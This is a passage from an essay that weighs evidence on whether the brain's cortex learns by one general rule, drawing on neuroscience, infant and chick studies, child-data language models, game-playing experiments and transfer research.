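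This is good evidence that one patch of cortex cannot simply replace any other, and Mountcastle also rejected the idea that it could. But Makin and Krakauer think an area's function depends partly on its long-range connections, which a stroke can also destroy. If the connections determine the function, every area could have a fixed function and still learn it by the same rule. Most of the evidence against reorganisation is therefore about wiring and doesn't settle whether all areas share a learning rule.

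### Faces and written words

Face areas appear in nearly the same place in everyone, so they could plausibly be an inborn module. But the three monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues raised without ever seeing faces did not develop normal face areas. A 2020 study by Ratan Murty and colleagues seems to support the inborn view. It scanned people blind from birth as they touched 3D-printed faces and other objects, and the usual face region responded more to the faces.

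The two results are compatible if the area needs some experience of faces, though not necessarily visual experience. Blind adults have touched their own faces all their lives and have spent decades listening to and dealing with people. The monkeys had little experience of faces through any sense, except perhaps by touching their own, and they were scanned while looking at pictures.

The result from blind people is harder to reconcile with Arcaro and Livingstone's view that the face area grows out of an early visual preference for certain shapes. People born blind have a face area in the usual place, even though they have never had visual input. Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest instead that long-range connections determine its position. For example, the region might have inborn links to areas that process information about other people. The scans fit two interpretations of such links. A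 supporter of specialised learning could call them an inborn preparation for faces, and a supporter of general learning could say that a general rule learns about faces wherever the relevant signals arrive.

Reading is a better test because, as Heyes points out, writing is too recent for evolution to have produced an area for it. The area that literate people develop is on the underside of the left visual cortex, in roughly the same place whether they read English or Chinese. To explain this, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed a theory of neuronal recycling in 2007, in which people learn a cultural invention by reusing an older circuit whose function is close enough to the new one, and the circuit's original properties limit what they can easily learn. For example, the visual system usually treats an object and its mirror image as the same thing. This helps people recognise a tiger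 from either side, but it interferes with reading and may be why children often confuse "b" with "d".

The objection about dormant programs doesn't apply to the reading area, because no genome contains a program for the alphabet. In a ferret's auditory cortex, by contrast, visual signals might switch on an inherited program for vision. The reading area can also learn to use touch. Makin and Krakauer mention that it was active when sighted people who had learned Braille read with their fingers.

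However, recognising letters is quite similar to recognising other small shapes. The reading area shows that cortex can learn a skill evolution never selected for, but only one close to what it already did. This is consistent with the visual cortex having its own learning rule, suited to shapes. To count as general, the same rule would also have to handle grammar or planning.

### O'Reilly's proposed learning rule

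In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis and the Astera Institute, claims to know the cortex's learning rule. He sets three criteria for a theory of this kind:

1. It must approximate a powerful, general-purpose learning algorithm that is known to scale to human-level intelligence.
2. It must work with the circuits that neuroscientists have found in the cortex and connected parts of the brain.
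3. It must explain in detail how the chemistry at each synapse carries it out.

O'Reilly argues that only backpropagation, the method used to train today's language models, meets the first criterion. It's unclear how a brain could send each synapse a signal of how much it contributed to an error. Some theories propose separate neurons that carry only error signals, but O'Reilly sees little evidence of this separation in the cortex. He proposes that the same neurons represent a prediction and then, a moment later, the actual outcome, and that the change between the two is the error.

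This takes place mainly through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Many fairly weak connections from layer 6 of the cortex make the pulvinar's neurons represent a prediction of what will happen next. Then a few very strong connections from layer 5 of a lower-level area fire in a burst, and the same neurons switch to representing what actually happened. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex. Because cortical areas excite each other in both directions, the change spreads to the neurons that helped make the prediction. A synapse strengthens if activity rose between prediction and outcome, and weakens if it fell. The cycle takes about 200 milliseconds, so the cortex could learn from about five predictions a second. An earlier paper on the theory, *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020), put the cycle at about 100 milliseconds.

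Each synapse then has to detect whether activity has risen. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes respond to the same calcium signal. CaMKII responds quickly and strengthens the synapse, while DAPK1 responds slowly and weakens it. Suppose activity jumps from 25 to 50 spikes per second. A moment later, the fast enzyme might be at a level that matches 45 spikes per second and the slow one at 35, so the synapse gets stronger. If activity drops from 50 to 25 instead, the fast enzyme might be at 30 and the slow one at 40, so the synapse gets weaker. When activity is steady, the two enzymes balance and the synapse stays the same.

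Jang and colleagues tested this prediction in 2026 with neurons in a laboratory dish. They stimulated the neurons on both sides of a synapse at one rate for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or another rate for 100 more, and repeated the pattern ten times. According to O'Reilly, the synapses strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50 spikes per second, weakened when it fell from 50 to 25, and did not change when it stayed at 25 or at 50. The result at a constant 50 is the most informative because, on the older Hebbian theory, synapses strengthen when the neurons on both sides are very active together, so this condition should have strengthened them most.

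This result is clear, but it comes from a single kind of experiment. It shows that some synapses respond to changes in activity, but not that the two enzymes work at the speeds the theory requires, that living animals learn this way, or that every cortical area does. Testing several cortical areas is especially important because Palmer and colleagues found regional differences in calcium machinery, and researchers could do this by repeating the experiment with neurons from each area. O'Reilly calls his conclusion "deliberately provocative" and says more extensive research is essential. He also reports that Axon, his computer simulation of the theory, learns a wide range of tasks. But his evidence that backpropagation can scale up comes from language models, and an approximation of it that works in Axon might not scale as well.

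His first criterion is also a poor basis for deciding whether the cortex is a general-purpose learner, because it assumes that the cortex is one. A theory in which each area had its own learning rule would fail the criterion even if the theory were true. O'Reilly can reply that the cortex is a deep network, and that backpropagation is the only known method that trains deep networks so well. That is a good reason to look for something like backpropagation in the brain, but evolution may have found a method that engineers have not.

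Even O'Reilly's account of the cortex includes more than one learning rule. He accepts that some output neurons in layer 5 learn differently, making quick and perhaps temporary changes that can link events several seconds apart. Every area might therefore share the same small set of rules, and that uniformity would still matter to engineers.

If O'Reilly is right, the main rule in that set is close to one that engineers already use. That would count against Sutskever's view that people learn from less data because they have better machine learning. The human advantage would then have to come mostly from something else, such as the brain's wiring, its inborn signals or the experience it learns from.

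## What infants start with and what a child's experience can teach

Infants have had little time to learn, so their early abilities are a clue to what the genome supplies. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that people start with core knowledge, a small set of systems for objects, agents, number and space. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* lists some of the expectations infants seem to have: that objects are solid and permanent and do not hover in midair, and that agents pursue their goals efficiently.

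Core knowledge is knowledge about particular domains, though a defender of general-purpose learning could accept it as another broad prior. The expectation that objects persist, for example, is useful for every object, including a chess piece.

### What looking time can measure

Infants can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look at things. In 1987 Renée Baillargeon published a famous experiment on whether infants know that a hidden object still exists. It went like this:

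1. An infant watched a screen, hinged to the floor of a small stage, swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. This went on until the infant lost interest, which psychologists call habituation.
2. With the screen lying flat, the experimenter stood a box behind it. The screen then rose and hid the box.
3. In one test event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the other, the experimenter secretly moved the box out of the way, and the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box had vanished.
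4. The experimenter compared how long the infant looked at each event.

The infants were already bored with the full swing, so they should have looked at it less if only novelty mattered. Infants aged four and a half months looked at it longer, presumably because they remembered the box and expected it to stop the screen. Control experiments without the box supported this reading. According to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, infants aged three and a half months also looked longer, but only if they had habituated quickly.

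Nine-month-olds often behave as if they knew less than this. When they watch an adult hide a toy several times in one location and then in another, they tend to search the first location. Jean Piaget took this as a sign that their understanding of hidden objects is fragile. Other psychologists reply that searching requires infants to coordinate knowledge with action, so the task may underestimate what they know.

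Looking time may have the opposite fault. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Kirsty Dunn and Gavin Bremner showed some infants a new object and others one object impossibly turning into another. Both groups looked longer than before, with no significant difference between them, so looking time couldn't separate surprise at the impossible from interest in the new. The infants who saw the impossible change made more social looks, which may be a better sign that something struck them as wrong. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* measured infants' pupils instead and found that 18-month-olds spontaneously kept track of hidden objects but 10-month-olds did not.

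Even a perfect measure would not show whether infants had learned the expectation, because a three-month-old has already had time to see many objects disappear and come back. Brain scans have the same limitation. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* found that activity in the visual cortex of two-month-olds already distinguishes kinds of objects, but two months of seeing might be enough to learn the difference.

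An inborn grasp of number might explain part of why people can learn mathematics, which matters for Sutskever's argument. In 1992 Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds looked longer when two dolls went behind a screen, one after the other, and only one was there afterwards. Critics suggest that the infants simply preferred a familiar sight, since they had seen a single doll at the start. In later experiments, six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. A rough sense of quantity might help a child begin to count, but it doesn't include fractions or proof, so people must learn nearly all of mathematics.

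### Helpers and hinderers

Many infant studies have also had very few participants. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up and a hinderer pushed it down. When offered both, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. This suggested that people start judging others' behaviour very early, and that the ability may be partly inborn.

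*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories. The researchers tested 1,018 infants and had usable results from 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. About 49% of those who saw the social version chose the helper. In another version the characters pushed a lifeless object, and about 56% of infants chose the one that pushed it up. Neither result differed reliably from chance. The researchers conclude that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

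*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference. The infants in that study were older, saw a story about a ball, and showed the preference by looking instead of reaching. Any of these differences might explain the result. The failed replication does not directly affect Spelke's claims about objects, which depend on other experiments, but it is a reason to be wary of any result from a few dozen infants. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* reviews a decade of such joint projects and reports that some findings replicate well and others do not. It adds that larger samples can't fix every problem with the methods.

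### Chicks that have seen one object

Researchers can't keep human babies from seeing objects before an experiment, so Justin Wood of Indiana University uses chicks, which can walk on the day they hatch. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which he hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two display walls. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object, meaning they become attached to it and stay close to it.

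In the second week, one wall showed the familiar object and the other an unfamiliar one. Wood tested 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new to the chick. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object, even when a new angle changed its image more than swapping in the other object would have. They must have learned what their object looked like, but they could have inherited the ability to recognise things from new angles.

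Wood and Spelke also worked together on an experiment closer to core knowledge, which Byrnes describes in *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*. Four chicks spent four days in a virtual world where an object went behind one of two screens and was still there when the screens dropped. Four others lived in a world where they saw the object turn up behind the other screen every time, thousands of times. In the test, all eight chicks stood mostly near the screen the object had gone behind, for at least the first 15 to 30 seconds, and the two groups did not differ. Eight more chicks that had never seen one thing hide another did the same.

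The samples are very small, but all the chicks behaved the same way, and thousands of contrary examples had no visible effect on them. This is strong evidence for a prior that does not come from seeing objects. It could be a bias in the chick's learning procedure, or the result of spontaneous waves of activity in the retina that train the brain before hatching. Byrnes suspects that no learning is involved, and that a brainstem circuit keeps track of where something important was last in view. If he is right, the behaviour is more like a reflex than knowledge that the rest of the brain can reason with. Humans may also need it less, since a chick must follow its mother almost at once and a baby can't crawl for months.

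### Networks with a chick's experience

Wood's group then tested how far a general learning method could get with a chick's visual experience. They rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around inside them, and trained networks on the images. The most general network in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares but, unlike a convolutional network, has no further built-in assumptions about space. This training used no labels and only pushed the network to produce similar internal descriptions of images that came within 300 milliseconds of each other. After 80,000 images, transformers of every size recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did, though the smallest scored lower than the rest.

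The 2024 study separates the contribution of a network's design from that of its training. On a task where guessing would score 50%, a convolutional network with 34 layers scored 76.1% before any training, and training added only about four percentage points. Training raised a 10-layer network from 60.1% to 88.9% and a four-layer network from 52.5% to 77.2%. A good prior and a good learning method can therefore largely substitute for each other on this task, so an adult animal's success is weak evidence of which one it used.

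In the comparison with chicks, the networks had information that the chicks lacked. To get answers from a trained network, the researchers added a simple classifier and gave it labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. No chick received labels or saw the unfamiliar object before the tests. When the classifier had labelled images from only one range, the convolutional networks did worse, though still well above chance. In a version without labels, most of the networks still reconstructed the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one.

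The transformers in the earlier study went through their 80,000 images 100 times, which comes to 8 million presentations. That is more than the roughly 3 million images that Pandey and colleagues estimate a newborn takes in during its first week, at ten a second. An instruction to treat successive images as similar is also a form of prior knowledge, because it assumes that the world changes slowly, which is true of nearly everything an animal sees.

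The networks' success refutes the important claim that no general learner could develop object recognition from seeing a single object. But chicks might reach the same result with inherited circuits instead. The networks also tended to succeed and fail at the same viewpoints as the chicks, but some angles may hide an object's shape from any observer.

Other failures that chicks and networks share are more informative. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* found in three experiments that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* ran the equivalent test on networks and reported that transformers share limitations with the chicks. One might have expected a specialised system for object shape to cope with line drawings.

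In these studies, the researchers chose which images the networks received, whereas a chick decides where to go and what to look at. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) gave artificial agents control of their own movement and an internal reward. The agents came to prefer the object they grew up with but tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, whereas nearly all the chicks could recognise theirs from new ones. In a talk in March, Samantha Wood (2026), a member of the same group, argued that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge from general networks coupled with bodies fitted to their domain. Her position is close to the third view, in which evolution shapes the learner's rewards and situation more than its knowledge.

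None of this explains the chicks in the unnatural world. A network that learned only by predicting its images should have learned from that world that hidden objects change places. To match the chicks, it would need a prior strong enough to outweigh four days of evidence.

### Networks with a child's recordings

For children, the closest equivalent is video from a head-mounted camera. Much of this research uses SAYCam, a set of recordings from three children. According to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), each child wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, and the recordings total 472 hours.

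In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks without labels on about 200 hours of video from one child. On average, their best networks did about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The networks learned broad categories, and they could fill in the rough outline, colour or texture of a partly hidden object but not its finer details.

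In the same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, including Lake, added words by training a network on 61 hours of video and speech from the same child. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) lists the data as 600,285 frames and 37,500 utterances addressed to the child. Training made the network's internal description of a picture more similar to its description of the accompanying words and less similar to that of other words. The network could then match a word to the right one of four pictures from the recordings about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did much worse with pictures of objects on a white background, so what it had learned about balls depended partly on the places where this child saw them.

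If the child was awake for 12 hours a day, the network's 61 hours of data covered less than 1% of the child's waking time between 6 and 25 months. The network also learned much less than the child. It linked some words to things, but it did not learn to speak or follow a conversation.

Later work has extended this result. Vong and Lake, in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data, and found that networks could learn words from each of the three children's recordings. The first result therefore did not depend on one child's recordings. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) trains networks on BabyView, a newer and larger collection with 863 hours of video from 31 children, though no single child had all of those experiences.

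*BabyVLM-V2* (2025) began with 478 hours of SAYCam and kept 138, after the researchers used another trained model to identify and discard clips in which the words and the picture did not match well. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) found that infants fairly rarely see a thing at the moment when somebody talks about it. A network trained only on the well-matched clips has therefore had help from a model trained on other data, while a child has to find the useful moments without that help, perhaps through an inborn interest in faces and speech.

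These networks have done worst on the kind of knowledge that Spelke thinks is inborn. *Learning Intuitive Physics* adapted the infant experiments for machines. The model watched pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and passed if its predictions were further off for the impossible one. Training on SAYCam brought no significant improvement. These expectations may need an inborn prior, but 472 hours is also a small amount of video, and a camera doesn't record what an infant learns by grasping and dropping things.

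### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky's best-known argument for inborn grammar is that children end up knowing rules that the speech around them does not determine. The usual example is the English yes/no question. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" might conclude that a question moves the first "is" to the front, or that it moves the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for simple sentences, but they give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the main clause's "is" produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", while moving the first "is" produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker would say.

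Chomsky claimed that people rarely hear questions of this more complicated form, so children have little evidence for the correct rule. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted 30 children aged three to five to ask such questions. The children made other mistakes, but never the one that comes from moving the first "is". Chomsky infers that children have a prior for rules about phrases and do not seriously consider rules about the order of words.

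Children might get the same preference from indirect evidence. In 2011 Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier gave an idealised learner a sample of child-directed speech and had it choose between kinds of grammar based on simplicity and fit. It chose a grammar with nested phrases, even though the sample did not include the decisive questions. The learner's preference for simplicity was general, but the researchers also supplied the candidate grammars, so it did not have to discover the idea of a phrase.

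Ordinary networks do not have that advantage. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two common types on transcripts of speech to children and tested them on yes/no questions. Both predicted the speech well, but their answers fitted the wrong rule better than the right one. This is good evidence that such transcripts are not enough for those two types of network, but much weaker evidence about general learners as a whole, because another one might succeed. The transcripts also leave out whatever children learn about meaning from what they see and do.

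### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests many more designs. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the challenge's two standard tracks, which limit a language model's training data to 100 million or 10 million words. Current commercial models typically train on trillions. The larger limit is roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence. Many of the tests present two sentences, such as "The dogs near the fence bark" and "The dogs near the fence barks", and a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

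The organisers reported that the winners of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) names the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks, a model that learns by filling in hidden words and changes which words it hides during training. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next word. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for the fourth round that covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

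A network with no hand-written grammar can learn a good deal of English syntax from about as many words as a child hears. But the rules allow a model to go through its text ten times, so it can read a billion words from a 100-million-word corpus, and they set no limit on computation. After the 2024 round, the organisers found a strong relationship between the FLOP an entry used and its score. Some of the reduction in data therefore comes from using more computation. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) also notes that only 39% of the first training sets was developmentally plausible, and cites research in English, French and German in which speech to children did not consistently help models learn grammar.

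*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. When a model has so little data, its behaviour depends mostly on its inductive bias, which comes from the architecture, the training method and the starting weights. The competition rewards teams for finding a bias that suits the tests, and teams have been searching for several years. A winning model may start with random weights, but people chose its design by keeping what worked. Natural selection might have tuned a child's learning procedure in a similar way, so a win for a "generic" network does not rule out a prior that favours language.

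### Impossible languages

Chomsky makes a different objection, that language models can learn languages humans could not, and so we can learn nothing from them about how humans learn. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission* (2024) by altering English text to follow patterns found in no known human language. In some versions they shuffled the words, and in others they put a verb's marker a fixed number of words after the verb, so that a speaker would have to count. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on each version. The copies learned ordinary English most efficiently and had the greatest trouble with random shuffling.

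*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found an even larger difference. GPT-2's final prediction error was 0.83 on natural English, 1.63 when the negation rule depended on whether a sentence had an odd or even number of words, and 1.81 when the sentences were reversed. The researchers had expected no difference, but they trained only one model for each language. The result for reversed sentences is also suspicious, because reversing a sentence neither adds nor removes information. An ideal predictor would find it equally predictable in either direction, so a gap this large must come partly from the model or how it was trained.

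Jeffrey Bowers argues in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the impossible languages GPT-2 finds difficult in these experiments are more complex or more random than English, and that it learns some other impossible languages easily. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) repeated the test with many more languages and alterations. In most cases GPT-2 learned the natural and the impossible version of a language about equally well, and the results did not separate natural languages as a group from impossible ones.

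The critics have the stronger argument. A general preference for order explains why shuffled English is hard to learn, and any learner that prefers simple patterns should have that preference. But a rule that counts four words is also simple, and GPT-2 avoids such rules much less firmly than human languages seem to. If people have a bias against these rules, GPT-2 does not have it to the same degree.

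Researchers know little about that human bias, because nobody can raise a child on an impossible language. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German-speaking adults some real rules of foreign languages and some invented rules that depended on word position. The adults learned both, but a brain area important for language became more active only as they learned the real ones. The main evidence that children could not learn rules that require counting words is that no known language uses them, but languages might lack such rules only because counting words is inconvenient in conversation.

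## How well people learn tasks that evolution did not prepare them for

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave adults an unfamiliar computer game and took away whatever might help them with it, to find out how much of people's speed comes from knowledge they already have.

### A game with the clues removed

In the first experiment, forty people played a small game in which a robot has to reach a princess by way of platforms and ladders. They had no instructions and had to work out which figure they controlled. They finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A program that learned by trial and error, with a built-in reward for curiosity, took about 4 million actions on either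 version, because it had no prior knowledge of what the pictures showed.

The main experiment used a larger game. The player had to fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and a hostile pink creature, and had to start again after each death. A different group of 120 people played each version. The shortest route to the door was the same in every version.

| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
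|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Pictures mislead (the spikes and the creature look like treats) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders, and no two of these look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
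| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual clues about objects are hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways, or reversing the controls, raised the time to about three minutes. When all the visual clues were hidden, people moved almost at random. So many dropped out that the researchers had to raise the pay. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the level.

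The pictures helped people guess what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When the key and the door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors matter more than specific knowledge, such as that keys open doors. The general priors are that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. But the versions that hid the general clues also hid specific ones. Plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and decoys added another 3.4. Disguising the empty space added 2.9 minutes, and making every platform and ladder look different added another 2.9. On these figures, the general priors were about as useful as the specific ones.

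The altered games might also have been harder for any learner. To check, the researchers ran their program on altered versions of a smaller game. Most of the changes didn't significantly affect its performance, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its convolutional network has a prior of that kind built in. This is decent evidence that people were slower because they could no longer use their priors. It isn't conclusive, because a cluttered screen could strain human eyesight and memory in ways that don't affect a program.

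### Evolved priors or learned ones?

The experiment cannot show where the priors came from. People must have learned that keys open doors. The habit of treating a distinct patch of colour as an object could be inborn, but adults have also had decades to learn it.

Dubey and colleagues use research on infants to try to narrow this down. Babies seem to have a basic notion of objects by two months and to group things by similarity at three to five months. They become good at recognising particular objects at 18 to 24 months. The researchers note that this order matches their ranking of how much each prior helps in the game. But the ranking is doubtful, and babies could have learned even the basic notion of objects in their first two months.

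Even in the hardest version in the table, the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left, and they probably assumed that the game had a goal. The researchers then made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls. They struggled to finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

By a rough estimate, the program still needed more than 60 times as many actions as people did, even though its game was easier. If people acted about 3,000 times a minute, as they did in the small game, they took 60,000 actions in 20 minutes, while the program needed 4 million. People's remaining advantage could come from the priors they kept, a better learning procedure, or both. It would be smaller against newer programs, which learn such games from much less experience.

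Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, the researchers hid rewards in what looked like empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### A program with human assumptions

If people learn games quickly because of their priors, a program with similar priors should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, EMPA, and compares it with 300 people on 90 simple Atari-style games. Everything on the screen was a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape.

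EMPA assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, and that some of them move by themselves, chase others or run away. It also assumes that objects affect each other only when they touch, and that the game ends when the number of objects of some kind reaches zero. It then repeats three steps:

1. It works out which rules best explain what it has seen. Each candidate is a complete set of rules in a language for describing games, and all candidates start out equally likely.
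2. It looks for gaps in its knowledge. If it has never seen two kinds of object touch, it makes a plan to bring them together.
3. It uses the most probable rules to imagine the results of different moves. It breaks distant goals into nearer ones, such as fetching a key before going to a door.

With only ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 games. But if each observation ruled out half of the remaining candidates, about 125 observations would identify the right one. Considering only a certain family of rules greatly reduces the data a learner needs, as it did for the learner who considered only "and" rules for the lamp.

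In a game called *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. Double DQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error and has none of these assumptions, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and had not won the others after a million. The researchers compared players over all the games by a measure of efficiency:

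efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67. EMPA also failed at many games when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random moves, so its success depended on both its assumptions and a good way of using them.

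EMPA had two large advantages over people. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to interpret a picture. The researchers also wrote the games in the same language that EMPA used for its guesses about the rules, so the true rules were almost always among its candidates. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match EMPA's assumptions less closely.

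People who study deep learning disagree about what EMPA shows. In an online discussion that included Byrnes, one commenter cited it as evidence that priors explain how quickly people learn. Another objected that EMPA isn't a deep learning system, so it can't explain why deep learning needs so much data. A third defended the evidence, arguing that known learning methods can match people when given informative priors, and that people do much worse when they can't use theirs, so the human learning procedure may be nothing special.

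The defence is reasonable for simple games. EMPA shows that good priors and planning are enough to learn them as fast as people do, without any undiscovered learning principle of the kind Sutskever suspects. But engineers wrote EMPA's priors by hand, and nobody knows how to write down the priors people use outside such games. A neural network would have to learn them from data, and the experiment doesn't show how much data that would take. Tsividis and colleagues also leave open whether people get these priors from evolution or from experience.

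### New patterns in a monkey's motor cortex

The physical state of the brain may also make some things easier to learn than others. In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues used a brain-computer interface, which lets an animal control a machine with its brain activity. They recorded about 90 signals from the motor cortex of each of two rhesus monkeys. A computer converted the signals into the movement of a cursor, which the monkeys had to steer to targets on a screen. Their ancestors never did anything like this, but both monkeys became good at it.

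At any moment, the activity consists of about 90 numbers, one for the firing rate of each signal, so we can think of it as a point in a space with 90 dimensions. But neurons influence each other, and the points occupy only a small part of that space. Suppose there were two neurons, A and B, whose activity always rose and fell together. On a graph of A against B, all the points would lie near a diagonal line. That line is a simple example of a neural manifold, the set of activity patterns that a group of neurons normally produces. In the monkeys, a manifold with 10 dimensions captured most of the variation that the signals shared.

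Sadtler and colleagues then changed how the computer converted activity into movement. Some of the new mappings required only patterns within the manifold. For example, when A and B became active together, the cursor might now move left instead of up. Other mappings required patterns outside the manifold, such as A becoming more active while B became less active.

Within a session of a few hundred attempts, the monkeys regained good control with mappings within the manifold. They made little or no progress with mappings outside it, although both kinds had disrupted their control equally at first. After using a mapping within the manifold, the monkeys were briefly clumsy when the original mapping returned, another sign that they had learned. In a later analysis, Sadtler, Oby and colleagues found that over a few hours the monkeys relied on a fixed repertoire of activity patterns and learned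 by connecting those patterns to different movements.

The manifold limits what a monkey can learn in an afternoon, but monkeys can go beyond this repertoire with more time. In 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues gave them several days of practice, and the monkeys began to produce new activity patterns that let them control the cursor.

The order in which patterns occur may be harder to change. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2024), Oby and colleagues challenged monkeys to produce neural patterns in a different order, such as 3, 2, 1 instead of the usual 1, 2, 3. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the monkeys could not do this even when they could see what was required and would be rewarded for success. Orsborn's commentary, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (2025), concludes only that these sequences "cannot change rapidly". That conclusion is safer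 because patterns outside the manifold also seemed almost impossible to learn until researchers allowed several days.

These limits may be learned rather than inborn. The monkeys had been using their arms for years, and that practice may have shaped the wiring that determines the manifold. Computer simulations in *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation* make this plausible. Artificial networks that had learned more movements could adapt to a disturbance faster, if what they had learned suited the new conditions.

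The experiments used a few animals and one area of cortex, so they don't show that people learn algebra in the same way. But they offer a physical explanation of why some learning takes hours and some takes days. Connecting an existing pattern to a new result is faster than producing a new pattern. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that this may be why people more easily learn skills related to ones they already have.

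### Chess lessons, brain training and school

Practising something difficult might also make people better at learning in general. Researchers test this by looking for transfer, which is improvement on one task from learning another. Transfer is called near when the tasks are similar, such as algebra and geometry, and far when they are dissimilar, such as algebra and Chinese.

Chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent than average, but this may only mean that intelligent people are more likely to take up chess or music and do well. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and memory training. They found small to moderate benefits for children's mental abilities and schoolwork, but the benefits were smaller in better-designed experiments.

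The choice of control group is especially important. If one group of children takes chess lessons and the other does nothing new, the chess players may do better simply because they received attention or expected to improve. An active control group, which takes up another activity, removes most of this problem.

*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) describes a "second-order" meta-analysis, which combines other meta-analyses. It covers 21,968 participants who trained with memory tasks, video games, music, chess or games that involve physical exercise. The average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 1.8 IQ points. When the researchers used only studies with active control groups and corrected for journals' preference for positive results, average far transfer fell to 0.00, while near transfer remained positive.

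Gobet and Sala write that far-transfer effects "do not exist". This is a fair summary for memory training, but they had only three suitable samples for chess. *Training Willpower*, a review of 16 meta-analyses, is less absolute, since four of them reported significant far transfer. However, the review counts improvement on a different kind of laboratory task as far transfer, which is a much less distant form of transfer than chess improving a child's arithmetic.

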